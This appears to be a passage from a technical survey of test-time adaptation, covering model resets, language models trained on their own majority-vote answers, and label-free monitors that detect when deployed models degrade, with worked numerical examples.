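In CCC, every step of a run lasts equally long, which might suit a fixed interval. Lim and colleagues therefore drew the durations at random from three values and repeated the test with one corruption order. On CCC-Hard, accuracy in per cent changed as follows:

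| Method | Regular schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| ROID | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| ROID with a reset every 1,000 updates | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| ROID with ASR | 21.2 | 21.6 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that a fixed reset schedule can hinder adaptation when changes are unpredictable. But ROID with periodic resets did better on the random schedule than on the regular one. Its advantage disappeared because ROID without resets improved by almost seven points. With ETA, which collapses without resets, periodic resets raised accuracy from 1.8% to 11.9% on the random schedule. Resets help most when a method would otherwise fail, but a single corruption order is weak evidence for any more specific conclusion.

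### Two very different results for EATA

Press and colleagues reported 8.7% for EATA on CCC-Hard in 2023, well above the frozen model. Lim and colleagues measured 0.82%, which is below it. The difference is not confined to CCC-Hard:

| Test stream | 2023, penalty weight 2,000 | 2023, penalty weight 100 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000-image stream | 41.8 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| CCC-Easy | 48.2 | 47.7 | 49.5 |
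| CCC-Medium | 35.4 | 36.5 | 39.2 |
| CCC-Hard | 8.7 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

EATA did better in the 2026 results than in the 2023 results on everything except CCC-Hard. One possible cause is a penalty that restrains the model less, since weakening the penalty in 2023 had a similar effect on three of the four streams. Another is that the 2023 version, unlike the official code, took the images for its penalty from the stream. Lim and colleagues ran all their methods in a shared code collection. Even the frozen ResNet-50 scored slightly differently (1.5% and 1.27%), so the model or the images can't have been identical.

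It is unclear which difference mattered. ETA with periodic resets, by contrast, scored 9.6% in 2023 and 9.8% in 2026. Published results disagree about whether EATA's penalty prevents collapse, so an engineer who relies on it should test the exact code that will ship.

### False alarms and missed failures

When a car turns onto a motorway, almost everything in its camera's view is another car. The model's predictions become concentrated because the road has changed, and ASR may reset a model that is working. If the new mix persists, C̄ catches up and provides a new baseline. On the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, ROID with ASR scored 49.1% with labels correlated in time and 49.5% on shuffled images, so these unnecessary resets did little harm there.

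Lim and colleagues go further and argue that such resets are useful, because a batch with skewed predictions also produces a skewed update. In one experiment, they lowered the threshold so that a correctly adapting model was reset more often, and accuracy rose. This was a single run on synthetic corruptions, and it measured average accuracy, which would hide a brief drop at a bad moment.

Missed failures are harder to deal with. If a model swaps cars and trucks, its predictions stay as varied and as confident as before, so none of these triggers fires. Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy, but they measured it with ETA on CCC-Hard, which they chose because the collapse there is so clear. The result is weak evidence about a model that degrades while still using all its classes. These triggers also have no guaranteed false-alarm rate, unlike some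 of the statistical alarms covered later.

Resets also cannot fix some failures. With batches of two images on a CCC-Easy run, ROID scored 0.1%, and ASR raised this only to 6.5%, while the frozen model scores about 34%. Statistics from two images spoil the predictions immediately, whatever the scales and shifts are. On a very small vision transformer, ROID scored 0.10% on CCC-Hard, the same as random guessing, and neither periodic resets nor ASR changed that.

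### Keeping several adapted models

After each reset, a model has to adapt again to conditions it has already seen, such as a tunnel that its camera passes through every day. ReservoirTTA (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) instead stores several adapted models, so that the system can return to an earlier one when the same conditions recur. This need not take much memory, since the adapted scales and shifts of a ResNet-50 make up only about 53,000 of its 25.5 million parameters.

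In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, ReservoirTTA did well where the shifts were moderate. On CCC-Easy, it gave the best accuracy of any add-on to EATA, 51.5% compared with 50.4% for ASR. On CCC-Hard, ReservoirTTA with EATA reached 7.6%, compared with 16.2% for ASR, and its nine runs ranged from 1.2% to 11.5%. Added to ETA, it scored 1.15% on CCC-Hard, slightly below the frozen model. Returning to a stored model is only worthwhile if the model was sound when the system saved it, which is hard to check without labels.

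ReservoirTTA did not help on the four repeated corruptions either, although it is designed for recurring conditions. By the twentieth round, ROID scored 38.0% alone, 37.1% with ReservoirTTA and 43.0% with ASR.

### Harm before the reset

A full reset at a fixed interval limits how long errors can accumulate, but not how bad the predictions get before the next reset. When Niu and colleagues ran Tent on heavy Gaussian noise with the group-normalised ResNet, the model began to collapse after about 120 batches. With a reset every 1,000 updates, it could keep failing for about another 880 batches, or just over an hour of images from the car camera. The reset can't correct the predictions already made, or the braking decisions that depended on them.

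A trigger can act sooner, but it may never fire, and then there is no limit on duration. Combining the trigger with a maximum interval between resets would cover this gap. A vehicle could also schedule its full resets for when it is parked, so that the drop in accuracy doesn't come during a drive.

The limit on duration holds only if the reset removes everything the model has learned since deployment. Soft resets leave part of the drift in place. ASR can leave the early layers untouched through many resets, and its penalty pulls the restored layers back towards earlier adapted values. A long test can therefore represent each later period between full resets, but not the periods between ASR's partial resets. A full reset must also restore any other state the algorithm carries forward, such as the teacher's weights, the optimiser's momentum and the running averages its filters use.

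## Language models trained on their own answers at test time

A language model can also update itself on unlabelled inputs, by answering a question many times and training on its most common answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, named this method test-time reinforcement learning. It suits questions whose final answers a program can compare, such as mathematics problems:

1. Sample 64 answers to the same question. The sampling is random, so the answers differ.
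2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the weights so that rewarded samples become more likely and the others less likely.

For step 4, Zuo and colleagues used GRPO, a standard rule that subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a fraction f of the samples matches the pseudo-label, each matching sample gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f) and every other sample gets −√(f/(1 − f)).

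Plain majority voting stops after step 2 and outputs the winning answer. The weights stay the same, so a wrong vote on one question can't affect the next, but every question requires 64 samples. After TTRL, a single sample may be enough, but the model keeps whatever it learned from the votes, including the mistakes.

### One question, 64 samples

Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.30 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45. The remaining 0.25 is spread thinly over many other wrong answers. Out of 64 samples, typically about 29 give the leading wrong answer, 19 give the right one and 16 give other wrong answers.

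The wrong answer leads the right one by an average of 64 × 0.15 = 9.6 samples, with a standard deviation of 6.8. It therefore wins about 91% of votes, the right answer wins about 7%, and the rest are ties.

When the wrong answer wins the vote with 45% of the samples, each of those samples gets a weight of +1.11 and every other sample gets −0.90. The update therefore lowers the probability of the right answer along with those of the rare mistakes. With a learning rate of 0.1 applied directly to the logits of the answers, one update raises the wrong answer from 45% to 46.6% and lowers the right one from 30% to 28.8%. The wrong answer then wins about 95% of votes. After ten such updates in a row, the wrong answer is at 61% and the right one at 19%.

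Taking more samples makes this worse. The wrong answer wins about 71% of votes with 16 samples and 99.7% with 256.

### The results of 2025

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after 80 passes. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 1.4 points.

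TTRL raised accuracy more than voting alone did. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a vote over 64 samples from the original model was right 66.4% of the time. After TTRL, the model's single answers were more accurate than that on average, and a vote over its new answers was right 85.2% of the time.

Wrong pseudo-labels were common in these runs but often did little harm. Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so when the pseudo-label was wrong, most wrong answers still differed from it and correctly got a reward of 0. In the 64-sample example, the errors are concentrated, so with a wrong pseudo-label only the 16 rare answers, or 25% of the samples, get the correct reward.

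### Right answers that disappear

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions through training. Across three small models, 44.5% of questions were reliably answered correctly from the start, and TTRL mostly made the models more consistent on them. Only 0.7% of questions went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%.

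The losses depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did worse on 53.8% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. The losses were not visible in overall accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1% for the Llama model. Lin and colleagues' description of the degraded questions as going from correct to incorrect cannot be true of all of them, because a model that ended up always wrong on 53.8% of the questions could score at most 46.2%.

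On MATH-500 questions that the Llama model ended up losing or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of votes at first but almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. They track it with the flip rate, the fraction of recent steps in which the pseudo-label changed. The flip rate is high while no answer dominates and falls once one does. In their runs, it fell before accuracy did, but a low flip rate alone doesn't show whether the dominant answer is right.

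Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied the same effect on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They counted a question as locked in once one option reached 95% probability. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the model's answer did not change on any of the 1,792 locked questions in those sets.

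Chance matters most at the start, when two answers are close and a few lucky votes can decide which one gets reinforced. In the simplest version of their theory, where each answer has its own logit, the runner-up wins with probability

P = Pr(Y > g/(σ√η))

where Y is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two logits, η is the step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. A larger gap or a smaller step favours the initial leader. In a real network the answers share parameters, so pushing down the other eight options also moves the two leaders, often unequally. When Hwang and colleagues included this effect, they could forecast the winners before training better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

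Questions also affect each other when they share parameters. The answer that led initially won on 68% of questions when 64 of them shared parameters, compared with a predicted 83% without sharing. These experiments used one-letter answers and models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the forecasts may not hold for long written reasoning.

### When a majority label is reliable

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour another answer. For questions with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability of the right one and m the number of samples. If ρ is above one half, the chance of a wrong vote is at most

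exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

At ρ = 0.6, this limit on the chance of a wrong vote is 28% for 64 samples and 0.6% for 256. If ρ is below one half, the same expression limits the chance of a correct vote. With more than two possible answers, the correct answer only needs to be the most probable one.

More samples therefore remove the second kind of error but not the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong but decisive majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because it looks the same as a right one.

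They also ran TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark with a fixed training budget, and reported the final model's score instead of the best score during training. Three runs collapsed, and four others ended with a lower score than the original model. The worst of those four was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

Entropy-based training did worse. RENT, the language-model counterpart of Tent, rewards an answer y of |y| tokens to a question x by

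r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σₜ H(tₜₕ token | x, earlier tokens)

so the reward is higher when the model is more certain of each token. In the same tests, 11 of RENT's 30 runs collapsed. Its groups had 8 samples and TTRL's had 32, so the difference may not come entirely from the reward.

### The case that wrong votes do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each update combines many questions, so it is wrong to treat a question as if it trained the model alone, as the 64-sample example does. In their measurements on three models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in its output. Wrong labels then matter only if their errors push the shared weights in the same direction.

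Let ε be the share of questions with wrong majority labels and B the number of questions in a batch. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors from different questions, and ρ_g the average alignment between the correct gradients. If errors and gradients are equally large, the size R of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, follows from

R² = ε (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

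Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the errors are unaligned (ρₑ = 0) and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on one model. R is then 0.44 with 30 questions and 0.22 with 256.

On five models, the estimated cosine between the expected majority-vote update and the expected update from true answers was 1 within the margin of error, so the two pointed the same way. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the update's direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed away from the correct one.

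Majority-vote training also corrected some wrong majority answers on problems not used in training. Of 134 hard MATH-500 problems, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer, and 13 of those had a correct one after 20 training steps.

This is good evidence that a wrong majority vote does not necessarily reinforce itself when the batch is large and varied. However, the cosine excludes questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. When all the answers are wrong, true labels produce no update, but a majority vote can still reward a mistake. The training runs also lasted only about 20 steps on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. True labels still improved accuracy more on MATH-500, where the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

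Wilson and colleagues themselves expect problems when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly and errors build up. Zuo and colleagues trained this way on AIME, making 80 passes over 30 problems. The disagreement between Wilson and colleagues and Lin and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks, because the former mostly measured single updates on varied questions, while the latter followed repeated training on small test sets.

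### Collapse across many questions

Over longer runs, a larger question set can make collapse more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on voting and on confidence, and found that training with any of them eventually collapsed after an early gain. Training on up to 128 problems was stable, but with 512 or more, models consistently raised their own reward without getting more answers right.

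Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model in which each question i has two possible answers and a logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The part uᵢ is specific to that question, and v is a preference that all questions share, such as a bias towards a certain number. With N questions, each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v gets signal from all of them. Adding questions therefore makes the model take longer to settle on a separate answer for each one, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. Once N passes a critical value, the model ends up giving every question the same answer. Doubling λ cuts that critical value to roughly a quarter.

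Ding tested this in simulations and with a small Transformer. Removing the shared direction from the Transformer prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But when the theory was used to forecast collapse from the network's initial state, it was right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

Wilson and colleagues also found weak evidence of such a shared direction. Over nine steps, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. Errors that nearly cancel within one batch may still add up over a long deployment.

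### Remedies that reuse the model's own answers

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCRL, which accepts the model's most common answer as a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. SCRL rejects weaker majorities because GRPO, the training algorithm, gives each matching sample more weight when the majority is smaller. It also penalises answers that are both rare (under 12.5% of samples) and more uncertain than average.

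In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) instead reward each answer by its share of the samples, adjusted for the model's uncertainty. Their method, DARE, also gives a bonus to confident minority answers and drops very rare answers.

The table shows the reward per sample in the 64-sample example, assuming all answers are equally uncertain and leaving out DARE's bonus and its removal of rare answers.

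| Rule | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Each rare wrong answer | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| SCRL, vote accepted | 0.45 | 0 | −0.11 | No |
| SCRL, vote rejected | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | No |
| DARE | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.02 | No |
| Checker that recognises right answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

SCRL would accept the wrong answer in about 56% of votes and the right one in fewer than 1%. It makes fewer harmful updates here, but almost all the labels it accepts are wrong. DARE leaves the right answer near the group's average reward, so it hardly pushes that answer down, but it still favours the wrong one. Its bonus can reverse that order only if the model is less uncertain when it gives the right answer.

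SCRL and DARE both improved on TTRL in their own tests. With 32 samples per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 16.8% to 26.9%. DARE outperformed TTRL on five benchmarks by an average of 2.6 points with one model and 2.0 with another.

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) groups samples with the same answer and gives more weight to groups whose written reasoning is similar and confident. If 19 samples are right, 29 are wrong and confidence is equal, the right group wins only if its reasoning is at least 28/18, or 1.56, times as similar as the wrong group's. Confidence doesn't help when the model is more confident in its wrong answers. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, *CoRE* improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for TTRL.

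Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, is designed to intervene before the right answer disappears from the model's samples. It reduces rewards while the pseudo-label is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers that make up at least a quarter of the samples, and often skips questions on which the model has settled on one answer after its samples were split. On the Llama model, it reduced the share of degraded questions from 60.2% to 28.0%. Wang and colleagues save a question's samples when they first become unanimous, and train the model on them again if a later vote disagrees. This can prevent the model from forgetting a correct answer, but it can also preserve a wrong one.

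According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most of these methods still depend on how often an answer appears. They can make better use of correct minority answers, but none can detect that a confident, consistent and common answer is false.

### Remedies that check the answer

An outside check can reward right answers even when a wrong answer wins the vote. He and colleagues describe several tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A program can test a proposed integral numerically at a few points, run generated code against its tests, or pass a proof to a proof checker. In the 64-sample example, such a check would reward the 19 right samples, and one update with the same learning rate would raise the right answer from 30% to 31.4% and lower the leading wrong one from 45% to 43.7%.

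An automatic check catches only the errors it covers, so code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. Many everyday questions have no automatic check. He and colleagues also report sustained gains when a model verifies its own answers, but the same misconception can then affect both the answer and the verdict.

### Fixed question sets and changing streams

None of the TTRL experiments above changes the kind of question during a run. Most train a model repeatedly on a benchmark's questions and test it on the same ones. Wilson and colleagues trained and tested on different questions, but all were mathematics problems.

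Zuo and colleagues did test transfer, and found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others. That is encouraging for a single change of topic, but the model had stopped updating before it was tested on the new questions. Zuo and colleagues list continuously arriving data as future work. The closest evidence on longer streams is the earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which language models trained on their own text got steadily worse, but that training didn't use votes.

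A customer-service model, for example, might see mostly billing questions one week and technical faults the next. Few questions would return 80 times, so lock-in on individual questions should matter less. A bias shared across questions could matter more, because every question would add to it. A trial should compare the adapted model with a frozen one that uses plain majority voting over the same number of samples.

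## Detecting failure when no labels arrive

In a trial, testers can compare an adapted model with a frozen one because they have the labels. After deployment, the operator usually has only the inputs, the model's outputs and its changing weights. Several monitors are designed to detect failure from these alone, and each relies on an assumption about what has changed.

### Identical inputs, different error rates

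Suppose a screening model calls a scan diseased whenever it shows a dark spot. In the source data, half of the patients have the disease, and the spot appears on 90% of diseased scans and 30% of healthy ones, so the model's error is 20%. At a new hospital, 84% of scans show the spot. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The disease is more common but looks the same (label shift). If 90% of patients have it, 84% of scans will show a spot, and the model's error is 12%.
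- Spots are more common but mean the same (covariate shift). A scan with a spot still has a 75% chance of being diseased, and a scan without one 12.5%. The model's error is then 23%.

An operator who sees only the scans can't tell which explanation is right. Watching the model adapt doesn't help either. Its updates depend only on the scans and the source model, so it would end up with the same weights in both cases.

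Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general result. Someone who knows the source distribution pₛ(x, y) and the distribution of deployment inputs pₜ(x) exactly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift leave a single possible pₜ(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. To prove this for two classes, suppose two versions of pₜ(y | x) are possible. Wherever they differ, one label is less probable under the first version than under the second. A classifier that picks that label has a higher error under the first version, although the inputs are identical.

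Estimating accuracy without labels is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and no estimator works for every kind of shift. Lim and colleagues note that even a very skewed output may not indicate failure, because the data may be skewed too.

### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

The reset triggers described earlier have no guaranteed false-alarm rate. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for adapting models whose false-alarm rate is guaranteed under a stated assumption.

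They track the running risk, which is the average expected error since deployment began:

R̄ₜ = (1/t) Σₖ Rₖ(pₖ), with k running from 1 to t

Here pₖ is the version of the model in use at step k, and Rₖ(pₖ) is its error rate on that step's data. The alarm should fire when R̄ₜ exceeds R₀, the source model's error rate on source data, by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points.

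An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at one moment chosen in advance, so even with labels it would not be enough for repeated checks. If an operator makes 100 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) raises this objection to rolling-window tests and to several common drift detectors. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, so the operator can check it after every batch.

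Without labels, the monitor needs a stand-in for the loss. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty, u = 1 − (highest class probability), and flag an input when u exceeds a threshold λ. A fixed threshold would stop working, since entropy minimisation makes the model more certain of everything. After each update, they therefore run the adapted model on 1,000 stored source images with labels and choose the λₖ that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. The criterion is the F1 score:

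F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of wrong predictions above the threshold, FN the number of wrong predictions below it, and FP the number of correct predictions above it. With batches of 32, the model has to process about 31 calibration images for every new image. A calibration set of 100 images worked nearly as well.

The model's true error equals the share of inputs flagged, minus those flagged although the prediction was right (false positives), plus those not flagged although it was wrong (false negatives). The monitor knows only the first of these three numbers during deployment. Assumption 1 covers the other two:

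average false positives in deployment ≤ false positives on source data + average false negatives in deployment

All three terms are shares of all inputs. If the assumption holds, Proposition 1 gives a lower limit on the running risk:

R̄ₜ ≥ τ × (average share flagged − false positives on source data)

The loss threshold τ separates low losses from high ones when the loss can take values between 0 and 1. When a prediction is either right or wrong, the factor τ drops out. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds an upper bound on R₀ plus the tolerance.

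### A worked alarm

Suppose the source model is wrong on 16% of the 1,000 calibration images. Schirmer and colleagues add a sampling margin of √(ln(1/0.025)/1000), or about 0.06. (The standard Hoeffding inequality divides by 2,000 instead of 1,000 and gives about 0.04, so their printed formula is conservative.) With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm threshold is 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.27.

In deployment, the monitor flags 45% of inputs, and false positives on source data were 8%. With τ at or near 1 and a margin of 0.06, the lower bound is 0.45 − 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.31. This is above 0.27, so the alarm fires. Whether it is right to fire depends on numbers that the monitor can't see:

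| What has happened | Flagged | Right but flagged | Wrong but not flagged | True error | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is often wrong and usually unsure when it is | 45% | 12% | 7% | 40% | 31% | Correct |
| The model is unsure but mostly right | 45% | 30% | 2% | 17% | 31% | False |
| The model is confidently wrong | 10% | 5% | 60% | 65% | Below zero | None |

Assumption 1 fails in the second row because 30% is more than 8% + 2%. It holds easily in the third row, where 5% is far less than 8% + 60%, yet the monitor misses an error rate of 65%. A confidently wrong model satisfies the assumption more easily than a sound one, and the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

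Checking Assumption 1 requires labels from the deployment stream to determine which flagged predictions were right. Schirmer and colleagues leave label-free checks to future work.

### How the alarm performed

Schirmer and colleagues ran the monitor with Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT, which trains on pseudo-labels while keeping predictions confident and varied. They allowed a total false-alarm probability of 20%. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the alarm fired for all four methods within 25 steps, or fewer than 800 images, which is under a minute of video from the car camera. It also fired on American school portraits when a model trained on pictures from 1930 to 1969 was given pictures from 1970 onwards. It stayed silent on clean ImageNet images and on satellite images for which the error rose slowly but remained below the threshold.

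A simpler monitor that used the uncertainty directly in place of the loss did much worse. It gave a false alarm on clean images with CoTTA and missed the failure on the portraits with every method.

The alarm also detected class collapse. Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused it by running Tent with a learning rate of 0.1 on the mildest Gaussian noise, and the alarm fired shortly after the model began assigning every image to the same class. A collapsed model is usually very confident, so the alarm probably detected the failure through recalibration. A model that predicts only one class gets nearly all of the 1,000 calibration images wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. Recalibration would not reveal a failure in fog if the model still did well on clear source images.

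Uncertainty was a poor signal for T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the final layer. It gave a lower bound so loose that the alarm failed under severe noise. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to these methods rescaling the class weight vectors at every step, which makes the uncertainty nearly the same for every image. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class vector worked better. An engineer needs a trial on labelled data to find out which signal suits a given method.

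Schirmer and colleagues checked Assumption 1 with the test labels and found that it held at most steps. It failed slightly at the start of the satellite stream, and throughout the heavy-noise stream for the unadapted source model. The monitor may therefore be unreliable when a system falls back to the frozen source model.

### Late alarms and correlated frames

The running risk is an average over the whole deployment, so a long period of low error can hide a sudden failure. Suppose the car's model has 16% error for 10,000 batches of 64 images, or about 12 hours, and then jumps to 90%. Even if the monitor has every label, the running risk passes 27% only after another 1,746 batches, or just over two hours. Restarting the average more often shortens this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their detection delays may be too long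 where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

The alarm also compares the adapted model with the source model's performance on source data, not with how the source model would perform on current data. In a test with slowly increasing noise, Tent had a lower error than the unadapted source model and crossed the threshold later, but still crossed it. An alarm can therefore fire while the adapted model is still better than the source model, which affects how the system should respond.

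The guarantee also assumes that the test inputs are independent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so one hard scene can produce a hundred flagged frames that together provide little more evidence than one. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related weakness in monitors for forecasting models, whose scores can be dependent because the forecast errors are. Overlap and adaptation can strengthen this dependence.

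Another option is a monitor that adjusts its own threshold on the live stream so that a fixed share of inputs, such as 1%, always raises an alarm. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this controls the false-alarm rate, even under adversarial shifts, but can make the monitor miss slow change. If a model's scores get gradually worse over a month, the threshold rises with them and the alarm rate stays at 1%. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by setting their threshold on labelled source images.

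### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

Other methods estimate the accuracy itself. Weighted Flips, which Press and colleagues developed from their work on the two phases of entropy minimisation, records the model's predictions on 1,000 images. It then runs RDumb for 1,000 updates and adds up the images whose predicted class has changed:

WF = Σ cᵢ, over the images that changed class

The weight cᵢ is the percentile of the model's initial confidence in image i, so a confident prediction that changes counts for more. The idea is that a model which already separates the classes well has few predictions left to change. Press and colleagues fitted a curve to labelled data, using clean ImageNet images and four held-out kinds of corruption:

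accuracy in per cent = 0.00036 WF² − 0.32 WF + 75.66

If 200 images change class and their average percentile is 0.5, WF is 100 and the estimated accuracy is 47%. Across 23 datasets, the estimates had a mean error of 5.75 points, about 30% lower than the next best method's.

This method is good for comparing datasets but less useful as an alarm. The reasoning behind it concerns the model's accuracy before adaptation, so it indicates how hard the conditions are, not whether adaptation has harmed the model. An estimate takes over an hour with the car camera, and its typical error is larger than a tolerance of five points. The method also has no false-alarm guarantee.

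### Dropout disagreement

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak et al., 2024) estimates the adapted model's current error from a single batch. It runs the batch through the model ten more times with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal activations, and measures how often the predictions differ from those made without dropout. This disagreement rate, D, equals the error rate on average if the dropout copies behave like independently trained models and the share of copies voting for a class matches the probability that the class is right.

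A failing model breaks the second condition, because its copies can all agree on the same wrong class. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by a factor that grows as the predictions become more skewed:

estimated error = D × (E_avg / E_max)⁻³

E_avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is its highest possible value. Lee and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy of each batch while a model went through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. Tent and EATA failed on this stream and CoTTA did not. The mean errors of three of the estimators, in percentage points, were as follows:

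| Estimator | Tent | EATA | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.3 | 76.6 | 36.3 |
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 11.0 | 1.7 | 46.1 |
| AETTA | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Average confidence differed most from true accuracy where the model had failed. Accuracy on stored source images clearly revealed the two failures but greatly overestimated the working model's accuracy. A team that has such images could use them as an easy check for severe damage to the model, but not to estimate accuracy in the field.

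Across six adaptation methods, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.2 on ImageNet-C. The error for SoTTA on ImageNet-C was 19.2 points. When Lee and colleagues used the estimates to trigger resets, accuracy rose by an average of 11.7 points, but it fell by five to six points for three methods that had been working.

The correction for skewed predictions assumes balanced classes. Suppose a ten-class model on a motorway correctly and confidently labels 80% of images "car" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. E_avg is then 41% of its maximum, and the correction multiplies the disagreement by about 15. If the dropout copies disagree on 5% of images, AETTA estimates an error rate of 74% for a model that is nearly always right.

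The ten extra passes also take time. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) avoids them by using the fragmentation of the model's prediction to decide when to stop adapting.

### Betting on entropy

In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) test whether the model's entropies still follow the same distribution as on source data. For each new image, they compute u, the share of source images whose entropy is no higher than the new image's. If the distribution hasn't changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5.

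The test then bets imaginary money against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a wealth S of 1 and updates it after every image:

Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁ × (1 + εⱼ (uⱼ − 0.5))

The stake εⱼ lies between −2 and 2, and the algorithm must choose it before seeing uⱼ. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the stream is. If fog pushes u up to 0.7 on every image and the stake is 1, the wealth grows by 20% with each image and passes 20 after 17. Real values vary, so detection usually takes longer.

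The test is sensitive enough to detect even the mildest brightness change in ImageNet-C. But it detects changes in entropy, and Schirmer and colleagues object that such changes may or may not reduce accuracy. Bar and colleagues themselves point out that a change in class frequencies alone could trigger it. The test can also miss changes because it checks only the average of u. If u moves to 0.1 for half of the images and to 0.9 for the other half, the average is still 0.5.

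Adaptation can also stop the test from raising an alarm without fixing the model. Bar and colleagues used the bets to train the model until its entropies matched the source distribution again, and the wealth grew more slowly as the entropies converged. On ImageNet-C, their method raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, so matching entropies often helps. But entropy doesn't depend on whether a prediction is right, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has recovered.

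### What a few labels add

A small number of true labels removes the need for Assumption 1. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label most of the inputs and use a few true labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error = error on unlabelled inputs by the second model's labels + (true error − error by the second model's labels), where the bracket covers only the labelled inputs

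Suppose the error rate measured against the second model's labels is 20% on the unlabelled inputs and 18% on the labelled inputs, where the true error rate is 30%. The estimated error rate on the unlabelled inputs is then 20 + (30 − 18) = 32%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the second model is, though a better second model makes it less noisy.

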